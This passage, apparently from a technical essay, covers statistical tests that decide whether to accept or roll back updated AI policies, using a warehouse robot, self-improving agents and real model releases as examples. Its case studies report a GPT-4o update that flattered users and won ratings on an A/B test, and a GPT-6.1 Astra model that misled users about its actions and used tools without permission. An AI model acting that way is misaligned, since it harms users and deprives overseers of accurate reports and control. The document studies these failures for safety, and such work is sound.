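A false acceptance occurs when the guard accepts an unsafe candidate, and a false reversion occurs when it rejects a safe one.

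The robot's limit is 2 contacts per shift. If contacts vary between shifts with a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 20 shifts has a standard error of 1.5/√20, or about 0.34. The simplest rule accepts a candidate whose measured average is at most 2. A candidate with a true average of 2.5 passes if its measured average is at least 0.5 too low, which happens about 7% of the time.

A stricter rule requires evidence that the candidate is safe. It accepts the candidate only if the 95% upper confidence bound, which is the measured average plus 1.645 standard errors, is below 2. With 20 shifts, the measured average has to be below about 1.45.

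| True contacts per shift | In truth | Passes the simple rule | Passes the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | safe | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1.5 | safe | 93% | 44% |
| 1.8 | safe | 72% | 15% |
| 2.2 | unsafe | 28% | 1% |
| 2.5 | unsafe | 7% | 0.1% |

The strict rule nearly eliminates false acceptances but rejects most safe candidates close to the limit. It would even reject the incumbent, at 1.5 contacts, in more than half of its tests.

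Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Reducing both takes more shifts. For a safe candidate with true average μ to pass the strict rule 80% of the time, the number of shifts has to be about

n = ( (1.645 + 0.842) · 1.5 / (2 − μ) )²

where 0.842 is the extra margin, in standard errors, that gives an 80% chance. A candidate at 1.5 contacts needs 56 shifts, one at 1.8 needs about 350, and one at 1.9 needs about 1,400. Halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number. Constrained learners tend to use their whole cost allowance, so they produce the candidates that are hardest to judge.

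Some guards do the opposite and restore the incumbent only when there is strong evidence of harm. Ctrl-Z, for example, tolerates a drop of up to 1.8 standard deviations. If the warehouse guard rejected a candidate only when a 95% *lower* bound exceeded 2, the candidate with 2.5 contacts would pass 56% of the time. For safety, a guard should require strong evidence that a candidate is safe before accepting it.

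Comparing a new policy with the incumbent takes fewer shifts when both face the same conditions, such as the same simulated shifts. If their contact counts have a correlation of 0.8, a paired comparison needs only a fifth as many shifts as an unpaired one. Pairing doesn't help when checking a policy against a fixed limit, because that test involves only one policy.

### Rare disasters

Suppose a candidate policy causes a serious accident in one shift out of 1,000. The chance that 20 test shifts include an accident is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. TD7's worst-episode rule would therefore miss this policy about 98% of the time, although it usually catches a robot that crashes in one shift out of ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one accident requires about 3,000 shifts, which is nearly three years at three shifts a day.

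The average number of contacts per shift doesn't reveal the problem either, because an accident that counts as 40 contacts adds only 0.04 to it if it happens once in 1,000 shifts.

A test without accidents is weak evidence that a policy is safe. Twenty accident-free shifts rule out only accident probabilities above 14% per shift, at 95% confidence. For larger n, the bound after n accident-free shifts is roughly 3/n.

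Measuring the accident rate takes longer than seeing one accident. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a typical goal as estimating the failure probability to within some factor of its true value. For a factor of two at 95% confidence, plain testing needs about ten accidents, which would take this robot about 10,000 shifts. The paper proposes learning a function that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions. Testers can then concentrate on the conditions with the highest predicted risk, such as a crowded narrow aisle. This should work best in a simulator, where accidents hurt nobody, and when the new policy fails in similar situations to the policies that supplied the training data.

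### Many candidates, many chances

A guard tests a new candidate after every update. If 100 unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, and on average five pass. A 1,000-round training run produces 100 unsafe candidates if a tenth of its updates are bad.

A test that passes only 5% of unsafe policies can still accept more unsafe policies than safe ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidates, 800 are just over the limit and 200 are safe, making 1.8 contacts. With 20 shifts, the strict rule passes about 5% of the unsafe candidates and 15% of the safe ones, so it accepts about 40 unsafe policies and 30 safe ones.

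Poor candidates can outnumber good ones. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the current version.

### The lucky checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the best score creates a further error, the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) notes that the winner's observed performance is biased upwards. If ten checkpoints all have a true average of 2.3 contacts, the lowest of their measured averages will typically be about 1.8. The guard would then restore an unsafe policy whose measured average is within the limit.

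When the checkpoints really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang's model gives the genuine share as

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true averages and e is the measurement error. With s = 0.2 contacts and e = 0.34, h² is about 0.26. The best of four candidates will on average measure 0.4 contacts better than the group, but will really be only about 0.1 better.

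In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a model proposed four rewrites of an instruction per round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items. Every round used the same items. With 16 items, the final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing a policy from a training run. They trained PPO on seven simulated control tasks, 30 times each, and estimated each policy's true return from 500 episodes. One rule kept the last policy, another used scores from the 50 most recent training episodes, and a third ran five separate validation episodes per tested policy, with an overhead of about 20%.

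The validation rule chose a better policy than each of the other rules in about two thirds of comparisons. When the last policy had fallen far below the best one so far, validation beat the last policy every time and the training-score rule 92% of the time. The training-score rule's results were much closer to those of keeping the last policy. The episodes it scored came from several successive policies, and the learner had already used them for its updates.

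Separate test episodes therefore help to choose a policy, at least when performance fluctuates. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies language models trained on worked examples, could not establish that selection by validation beats keeping the final checkpoint. Even when the choice is good, the selected policy's score is inflated. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, reporting the best checkpoint for each benchmark gave average scores 1.7 to 2 points higher than reporting one checkpoint at a fixed training budget. Some of that gain may be real, but the scores used for selection can't show how much.

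As in the 2015 procedure, the remedy is a final test on data not used to make the choice. The checkpoint that seemed to make 1.8 contacts would average about 2.3 in 20 new shifts. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

Repeated tests on recorded shifts or fixed simulator scenarios reuse the same data, while each live shift provides new data. Reusing old scores also causes errors. If the incumbent measured 1.2 contacts by luck, a guard that compares candidates with that figure will reject candidates that are just as good as the incumbent. Hu and Tang call a similar effect "lock-in". Their results are consistent with lock-in but don't isolate it as the cause, and drawing new test items every round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. For the warehouse,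 running the incumbent again alongside the candidate avoids relying on the lucky score.

### Drift under the threshold

A guard that compares each candidate only with its predecessor can accept a series of small declines that add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating.

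Their test accepts an update if it is better on at least one measure and worse by no more than a fixed margin on any other. In one simulation, each update lost half the margin on one measure and gained a quarter of it on the other, and the two measures took turns. For the warehouse robot, with margins of 20 parcels and 0.2 contacts, the sequence would look like this:

| Policy | Parcels per shift | Contacts per shift |
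|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | 1.50 |
| Candidate 1 | 390 | 1.45 |
| Candidate 2 | 395 | 1.55 |
| Candidate 20 | 350 | 2.00 |
| Candidate 22 | 345 | 2.05 |

Each candidate is an acceptable trade compared with the one before it, yet the robot ends up worse on both measures. Comparing candidate 2 with the original policy would have stopped the decline, because candidate 2 is already worse on both.

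But comparing updates with a single fixed version isn't always enough. In another simulation, the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Comparing each update only with the initial version gave the worst results, because an update could lose all the progress made since that version and still pass. Feng and colleagues controlled the drift by requiring each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version. But comparing only with the latest version gave the best average performance in this simulation, because each test was less strict.

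The warehouse's limit of 2 already provides a fixed reference for contacts. A guard that enforces this limit would reject candidate 22 if it could measure contacts precisely enough, but it would still let contacts rise from 1.5 to 2. Also comparing candidates with earlier policies prevents that rise. Because a candidate has to pass every comparison, adding more doesn't increase false acceptances, but it increases false reversions.

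### A shrinking error allowance

The probability of at least one false acceptance in a whole run is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the individual tests, whether or not the tests are independent. A guard can therefore control the risk for the run by giving each test a smaller allowance than the one before. One schedule gives test number k the allowance

δₖ = δ / ( k(k + 1) )

where δ is the total for the run. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the allowances never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. The count has to include failed tests, since each one gave a bad candidate a chance to pass.

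With δ = 5%, the strict rule has these requirements:

| Test number | Error allowance | Shifts for a candidate at 1.8 contacts to pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 440 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 970 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 1,560 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 2,140 |

The allowance for the 1,000th test is 500,000 times smaller than for the first, but the 1,000th test needs only about five times as many shifts. These figures assume that averages follow a normal curve, an assumption that becomes doubtful for such tiny probabilities.

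If the guard ran only 20 shifts per test, even an excellent candidate with 1 contact per shift would pass the 100th test only about 8% of the time, and learning would almost stop. Feng and colleagues limit the problem by counting errors only within a recent window, so older tests no longer use up the error allowance. The guarantee then covers that window instead of the whole run.

### Tests that allow continual checking

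If a robot is clearly dangerous, the guard can reject it before the full 350 shifts are over. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because stopping early to reject a candidate can only reduce false acceptances. Accepting early can break the guarantee. If the guard applies an ordinary 5% test after every shift and accepts the candidate the first time it passes, the candidate gets many chances to pass by luck. Even a policy exactly at the limit would eventually pass if testing went on for long enough.

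An e-value avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with wealth E = 1 and bets that the robot averages fewer than 2 contacts. After a shift with x contacts, the wealth becomes

E ← E · (1 + λ(2 − x))

where λ is the size of the bet. If the robot really averages 2 or more contacts, the bets are at best fair, so the gambler has no way to make money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then shows that the probability of the wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. The guard can check after every shift and accept the candidate as soon as E reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false acceptance.

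The wealth must never become negative, so if a shift can have up to 50 contacts, λ can be at most 1/48. At that setting, a single shift with 50 contacts reduces the wealth to zero, and the candidate can then never pass. A robot that touches nothing passes after 74 shifts. One that averages 1.5 contacts per shift typically needs about 300 shifts, compared with 56 in the fixed-size test, and one that averages 1.8 needs about 800, compared with 350. Although the e-value test needs more shifts in these two cases, it requires neither a normal curve nor a number of shifts set in advance.

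### PACE

Two recent methods apply these ideas to agents that modify themselves. Neither involves a constrained control task like the warehouse robot's, so they provide evidence about acceptance rules but not about keeping cost below a limit.

In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a second model edits the instructions given to small language models, one change per round. The usual greedy rule accepts an edit whenever it raises the score on a fixed set of 40 problems. PACE instead runs the old and new instructions on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. On each remaining problem, it bets half its wealth on the new instructions. If they succeed where the old ones fail, the bet wins and the wealth is multiplied by 1.5; otherwise the wealth is halved. Starting from 1, the wealth passes 20 after eight straight wins.

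In one experiment on school mathematics, the starting instructions contained a deliberately harmful line, so removing it was a real improvement. In the other, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. ZayxShawn checked each accepted edit on 120 separate problems and called it false if it didn't improve accuracy.

| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Edits accepted per run, greedy | Of these, false | Edits accepted per run, PACE | Change in accuracy, greedy | Change in accuracy, PACE |
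|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement available | 1.5 billion | 3.4 | 42% | 1.0 | +57 points | +57 points |
| Real improvement available | 3 billion | 3.0 | 30% | 1.0 | +54 points | +74 points |
| No large improvement | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | 0.3 | −5 points | 0 |
| No large improvement | 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | 0.3 | −3 points | −1 point |
| No large improvement | 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

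PACE clearly accepts fewer useless edits. Its effect on accuracy is less certain because each figure averages only three to five runs and the greedy results varied widely. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE, so the results are stronger evidence for using some statistical test than for using e-values in particular.

PACE can also miss real improvements. When each bet is half the wealth, the wealth tends to grow only if the new instructions win more than about 63% of the problems that count. An edit that wins 60% of them is an improvement but will usually fail the test. When ZayxShawn made the harmful line milder, PACE gained 14 points and the greedy rule gained 18.

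The 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so PACE could still falsely accept about five of 100 useless candidates on average. PACE also reuses the same 40 problems throughout a run, and ZayxShawn relies on the experiments to assess the effect of that reuse.

Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs were less favourable to statistical tests. They did not include PACE, but an ordinary paired test and two other cautious rules failed to beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The paired test missed 7 points of improvement in one setting and 12 in another. Greedy acceptance also caused no significant loss of accuracy in the setting chosen to check for one. But in these experiments, a missed improvement counts as much as an equal loss. A warehouse operator would consider the loss worse, because a false acceptance can injure someone, whereas a false reversion means fewer parcels handled.

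### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for systems that learn from noisy data. In 2025, Wu, Yin and colleagues proposed replacing the proof with a statistical test and a shrinking error allowance. They develop this method in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2026).

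Like the 2015 procedure, it chooses a candidate using one set of data and tests that candidate on another. It also reserves an error allowance before each test, which cannot be reused even if the candidate fails. If each test is valid, the probability of *ever* accepting a change that doesn't improve the chosen measure is at most δ.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues ran the program 2,000 times, each time letting it adjust the settings of a numerical integration routine over 40 rounds. When it accepted candidates after a check on just eight sampled tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement, compared with none under the full procedure. The full procedure raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7% and needed about nine times as many evaluations.

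The shrinking allowance contributed little to this result. Testing each candidate at a constant 5% level also produced no false acceptances and used slightly fewer resources. In a second set of experiments, with artificial data, the shrinking allowance reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect rather than harmful ones, and final performance was lower. A constant level happened to be adequate in these experiments, but only the shrinking allowance guarantees a limit on the chance of a false acceptance over the whole run.

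A small allowance makes a test less likely to accept real improvements, most clearly when they are modest. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test at the 5% level with at most 512 observations had a 29% chance of accepting a small real improvement. With the allowance for the tenth test, the chance was under 5%, and even the best possible test would have reached only 15%.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee concerns average performance, and they state that it does not bound catastrophic losses in rare cases. A robot that causes one accident in 1,000 shifts could therefore pass because its average performance is better.

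### When acceptance changes the conditions of the test

All these tests assume that the candidate will run under the same conditions in which the guard tested it, but accepting the candidate can change those conditions. During 20 test shifts, the warehouse staff may keep their distance from an unfamiliar robot. After a month of smooth driving, they may walk much closer, and the same policy may then make more contacts.

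Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, addresses this difficulty with a gate based on the Statistical Gödel Machine. It accepts a change only if

L − ε · W ≥ −t

where L is a lower confidence bound on the improvement, W measures how much the results of the two versions differ in distribution, ε is the assumed sensitivity of the environment to a change in the agent, and t is a small tolerance. If L is 0.3 contacts, W is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, the corrected improvement is −0.1, and with zero tolerance the gate rejects the candidate.

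The correction requires knowing ε, which a 20-shift test can't measure if the staff change their habits later. It also penalises large improvements, because W is always at least as large as the difference between the two averages. If ε is 1 or more, the corrected improvement can never be positive. Sengupta doesn't settle whether the error guarantee still holds when the agent proposes its own changes and each accepted change alters the distribution. He also left this gate out of his live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so they provide no evidence on how well it works.

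In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) account more explicitly for change over a whole run. They add up the guaranteed improvements from accepted changes and subtract an amount for the total shift in the tasks that users bring. They also require fresh reference data after every acceptance, because the earlier data describe the previous incumbent. The warehouse could likewise keep counting contacts after acceptance and test the incumbent again once the staff are used to it. If the incumbent fails that test, the guard needs an older policy that is safe under the new conditions.

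## When the monitor measures the wrong thing

P1 requires the monitor to measure the harm that matters. The bumper sensor violates this premise because it doesn't detect near misses. More shifts don't fix this. They only make the contact count more precise, shrinking the 95% margin of error around 1.5 contacts from about 0.66 after 20 shifts to about 0.03 after 10,000. Confidence bounds and e-values don't help either, because they control errors only about the quantity the monitor records.

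### A world model that improved while its plans failed

A measure that seems sensible can have little to do with the harm. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) studied an agent that plans with a world model, a network that predicts the next observation and reward for any action. The task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated craft must land softly on a pad. They trained the world model on flights by human pilots. At every step of a landing, a planner tries hundreds of action sequences inside the model, picks the one with the best predicted result and carries out its first action.

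The policy here is the planner and the world model together, so each checkpoint of the model gives a new candidate policy. The obvious way to check a candidate without flying it is to measure validation loss, the model's prediction error on human flights it didn't train on.

Eight runs used identical code with different random seeds, and five of them collapsed. Validation loss kept improving through the collapses. Among five runs that Smolyanskiy and Shock compared more closely, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return.

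Runs with the same configuration also differed. With one seed, a run on one type of graphics card reached a smoothed return of 99 and then fell to an average of −32 over its last ten checkpoints. With the same seed, data and settings, a run on another card peaked at 168 and had a final average of 158. Smolyanskiy and Shock could not identify which difference in training caused this. A warning sign that works for a guard in one run may therefore fail in the next, even with the same settings.

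Earlier versions of the paper claimed that a statistic computed from the model's internals could predict collapse. The claim was based on a single run, in which the statistic's correlation with return was −0.71. Across further runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and the paper withdrew the claim. A detector built on the statistic caught two collapses, missed seven and raised one false alarm.

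They then screened 108 summaries of offline measurements from 17 runs. None passed a test that corrected for the number of summaries tried. The best one had a correlation with an absolute value of 0.82 with one of the two measures of collapse, but in 12 new runs its correlations were close to zero.

Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that offline measures can miss a collapse because they evaluate predictions on recorded situations or over short stretches simulated by the model, while a collapse develops over hundreds of steps chosen by the planner. Much of the task's reward also depends on rare final events. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, but when the model simulated a recorded crash 25 steps ahead, it predicted a loss of only 7 to 10. It made this error in healthy runs too, so the error doesn't explain which runs collapsed. But it shows that a model can predict ordinary flight well while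 greatly underestimating the penalty for a crash.

Or's controller accepts an update if the error on 16 held-out examples stays low, which is the same kind of signal as validation loss. If it had used validation loss during these collapses, it would probably have accepted checkpoint after checkpoint. The 2015 procedure of Thomas and colleagues also works from recordings, but it estimates the candidate's return, which is the right quantity.

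The alternative is to test the candidate by flying it, and Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a small number of such tests. In their simulator, 20 landings per checkpoint took only computing time. In a warehouse, measuring the right thing requires letting the candidate act, so satisfying P1 makes P3 harder to satisfy. Almost all the evidence comes from one task. On a second task, in which an arm reaches for a target, none of the eight runs collapsed.

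### Averages that hide a tail

The monitor may record the right events and still summarise them badly. Smolyanskiy and Shock compared two finished policies over 100 landings each. The policy trained in the world model averaged 189.5, and the one trained in the simulator averaged 183.7. The first made more perfect landings (70 against 49) but also more catastrophic ones (five against one). A guard that compares averages would register no meaningful difference. The difference in catastrophes is itself uncertain, since two equally risky policies would produce a split at least this uneven about a fifth of the time.

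A model's average safety can improve while its worst cases get worse, as in this invented example with a language model. The incumbent answers each of 100 dangerous requests safely 95% of the time. After an update, the candidate answers 95 of the requests safely 99% of the time and the other five only 40% of the time.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, 95 requests | 95% | 99% |
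| Safe answers, 5 requests | 95% | 40% |
| Average over all 100 | 95% | 96% |

The average rises by a point, so a guard that checks the average accepts the candidate. But someone who makes one of the five requests is now 12 times as likely to get a dangerous answer.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that even if the average decline is limited to μ, nearly a share μ/τ of the examples can decline by more than τ. With μ = 0.02 and τ = 0.1, that is almost 20% of the examples. Their proof counts only declines. If improvements can offset declines, as in the table, a limit on the average restricts the share of large declines even less.

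Their remedy for fine-tuning language models is a chance constraint, which limits how many examples may get much worse. For each of several thousand dangerous or sensitive requests xᵢ with a recorded safe answer yᵢ, they measure

Δᵢ = log π_ref(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log π_new(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where π_ref is the model before fine-tuning. A Δ of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less probable. The constraint is that the share of examples with Δᵢ above τ is at most α. Entesari and Fazlyab set τ to 0.1 and α to 5%.

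A plain count gives a learner no direction in which to improve, so they replace it with an overestimate that changes gradually. At their settings, the overestimate works out as the average of 10 · max(Δᵢ, 0), and the constraint becomes

average of max(Δᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005.

This is again a limit on an average, but a strict one, and gains on some requests can't offset losses on others. When an ordinary training step would break the limit, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents this. Entesari and Fazlyab report that the method consistently did better than existing defences on three tasks, with three models, when half the training examples were harmful.

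A guard could use the same rule to judge finished candidates, much as Canary and SteinGate use more than the average cost of an episode. The designer still has to choose α. The candidate in the table fails if at most 2% of requests may drop by more than 10 points, but passes if the limit is 5%. Δ is also a proxy for safety because it tracks the probability of one recorded answer, so a model that starts refusing in different words would appear to have got worse.

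### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to Infobae (2026), one user wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine.

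OpenAI trains these updates partly with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals with different weights. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

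Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. A small number of users had tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model at length said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had research under way on related problems.

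OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease about the update. It released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to revealing this fault because it measured users' ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage. The new reward signal had trained the model to earn better ratings, so the model would do well on the test despite the fault. Adding more users would only have made the misleading results more precise.

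Later research supports the point about preferences. A 2026 Stanford study in *Science*, summarised in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, found that 11 models sided with people in personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. OpenAI had earlier concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

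The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes users' protests on social media and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the model "too sycophant-y and annoying".

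Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

This was a deployment rollback, and it worked. OpenAI still had the previous version, and users got back a model with more balanced answers. The failure was in P1, and it made P3 harder to satisfy because the fault became apparent only after the model had reached all of ChatGPT's users, then about 500 million a week. A rollback guard with the same tests would also have accepted the candidate and made it the incumbent.

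Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also planned an early-testing phase that users could opt into.

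### When the last checkpoint is not the safest

A candidate is worse on a single measure if its score is lower, but with several measures it can be better on some and worse on others. Somebody then has to decide how the measures compare before the candidate can be called worse overall. For example, if the warehouse robot moves ten more parcels and makes 0.2 more contacts, testing alone can't show whether it has improved.

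OLMo 3, an open family of language models, provides a real example. Its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training, and Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested 12 of them with harmful requests. Training splits from one base model into an Instruct branch and a Think branch, which learns to write out its reasoning before answering. The model in each branch first imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), and finally goes through reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the final answer gave substantive help with a harmful request on two benchmarks.

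| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The final Instruct model is much safer than the base model but less safe than its own earlier checkpoint. Its unsafe rate on AILuminate is about twice the checkpoint's. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches. In the Think branch, one benchmark shows that the model became safer after supervised fine-tuning, and the other does not. Latif and colleagues sampled only one response per request and used an automated judge, so the smaller differences may be noise.

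Whether a guard accepts these checkpoints depends on its rule. A limit of 10% on both benchmarks accepts the final Instruct model and rejects both Think models. A rule that safety may never decline rejects the final Instruct model too, and keeps a checkpoint without any of the later training. That training presumably had some value, which tests with harmful requests don't measure.

It also matters which output the monitor scores. The table covers only final answers, but a model that reasons in visible text can give harmful help in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer, so Latif and colleagues score the two separately. They also tested four sizes of Qwen3, a model family whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With identical weights, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at every size, for instance from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters. Testing a policy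 in one mode may therefore be a poor guide to its safety in the other.

### Less flattery, more errors

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model that ChatGPT gives to users on its free and cheapest plans. The update was an attempt to make answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae, OpenAI's addendum to the model's system card, a technical report on its safety, shows higher rates of factual error than in the version of 7 October on all six measures. The addendum presents these errors only in a chart. It gives figures for the health tests:

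| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The decline on MentalHealthBench is probably real. The new version's score has a standard error of about 0.97, and if the old version's was similar, the difference is 2.2 standard errors. Some of the smaller declines may be due to chance.

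The guard's decision also depends on which version it uses as the reference. The updated model still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model, so a guard using Luna as the reference would have accepted it on this measure, while one using its immediate predecessor would have rejected it.

Infobae also cites the specialist site *Mixed*, which observed that OpenAI's release note included no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Outsiders can therefore see some of what the update made worse, but not how much it reduced flattery.

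A rule that no measure may decline would have blocked the update, and the flattery would have stayed until OpenAI found a version that was no worse on any measure. Such a rule preserves what the current policy does well, but it also preserves any fault that can't be corrected without lowering another measure. In the warehouse, it would reject a candidate that cuts contacts from 1.5 to 0.5 per shift but moves 399 parcels instead of 400.

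Noise makes the rule even stricter. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent will score lower on each measure about half the time. With the 11 scores in the Luna comparison (six for factual errors and five for health), it would pass only once in 2,048 tests if the errors were independent. Related measures tend to move together, so the real chance would be higher, but still small.

OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling a release scheduled for that same October and planning further reinforcement learning. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, the model had overcome an earlier tendency to be lazy, but it misled users about its actions more often and used tools without permission. The two decisions suggest that OpenAI will block a release over more deception or unauthorised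 action, but not necessarily over somewhat more factual errors.

This kind of ranking is more workable than a ban on every decline. The guard can enforce absolute limits on the gravest harms, allow a small decline on other measures and require an improvement only on the measure the update targets. The warehouse rule of at most 2 contacts and at least 90% of the incumbent's parcels is a simple version of this. Somebody still has to decide which of these rules applies to each measure, which can be difficult because a user can be hurt both by a wrong answer about a medicine and by flattery that encourages them to stop taking it.

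### Adding more measures

Developers often respond to a missed harm by adding a test for it. This is reasonable, since a test for sycophancy would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update. The list of tests has grown long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the 7 October version, has separate sections on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations, obeying restrictions and deceiving users, among others.

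Each added measure can raise false alarms, which accumulate across measures just as false acceptances accumulate across candidates. If the guard rejects a candidate for a significant decline on any of 50 independent measures, each with a 5% false alarm rate, it will reject a candidate no worse than the incumbent 92% of the time.

The operator can bring the total false alarm rate back to about 5% by requiring stronger evidence from each measure, so that each has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A real decline of two standard errors on one measure then triggers that measure's alarm only 14% of the time, compared with 64% when its false alarm rate is 5%. Adding measures therefore makes the guard less sensitive to the harms it already covered, unless the operator also collects more test data.

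Measures can also be faulty. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected its published HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A guard that relied on such scores could have rejected a good candidate or accepted a bad one, and repeating the same evaluation would not have exposed the mistake.

New tests mostly cover harms that people have already noticed. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) describes an OpenAI factuality test that uses real conversations in which users flagged an error. The test therefore misses false answers so convincing that nobody questioned them, and those may be the most harmful. OpenAI likewise created new evaluation sets when it updated GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress, after ChatGPT had already been using an earlier version of the model for weeks.

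No list of measures covers a harm that nobody has thought of. Letting people watch the policy without telling them what to look for can help. OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the GPT-4o fault before release, and they had no test for it. But an impression that something is off has no known error rate, and some of the testers' concerns were about style, so a guard that acted on every such impression would reject many good candidates. A reasonable compromise is to let an unexplained complaint delay a candidate until someone has investigated, while the incumbent stays in use.

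It also helps to keep some measures out of training. Once a model is trained on ratings, good ratings are weaker evidence that it is good. The warehouse operator could reward parcels, penalise contacts and ask the staff every week how they feel about the robot, without giving their answers to the learner.

If the staff then complain that the robot passes too close, the operator can install a proximity sensor and count near misses. But every stored checkpoint passed its test when the monitor counted only contacts, so the incumbent may cause as many near misses as the candidate it would replace. The operator has to retest the incumbent with the new sensor before calling it safe.

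## When restoring the old policy does not restore safety

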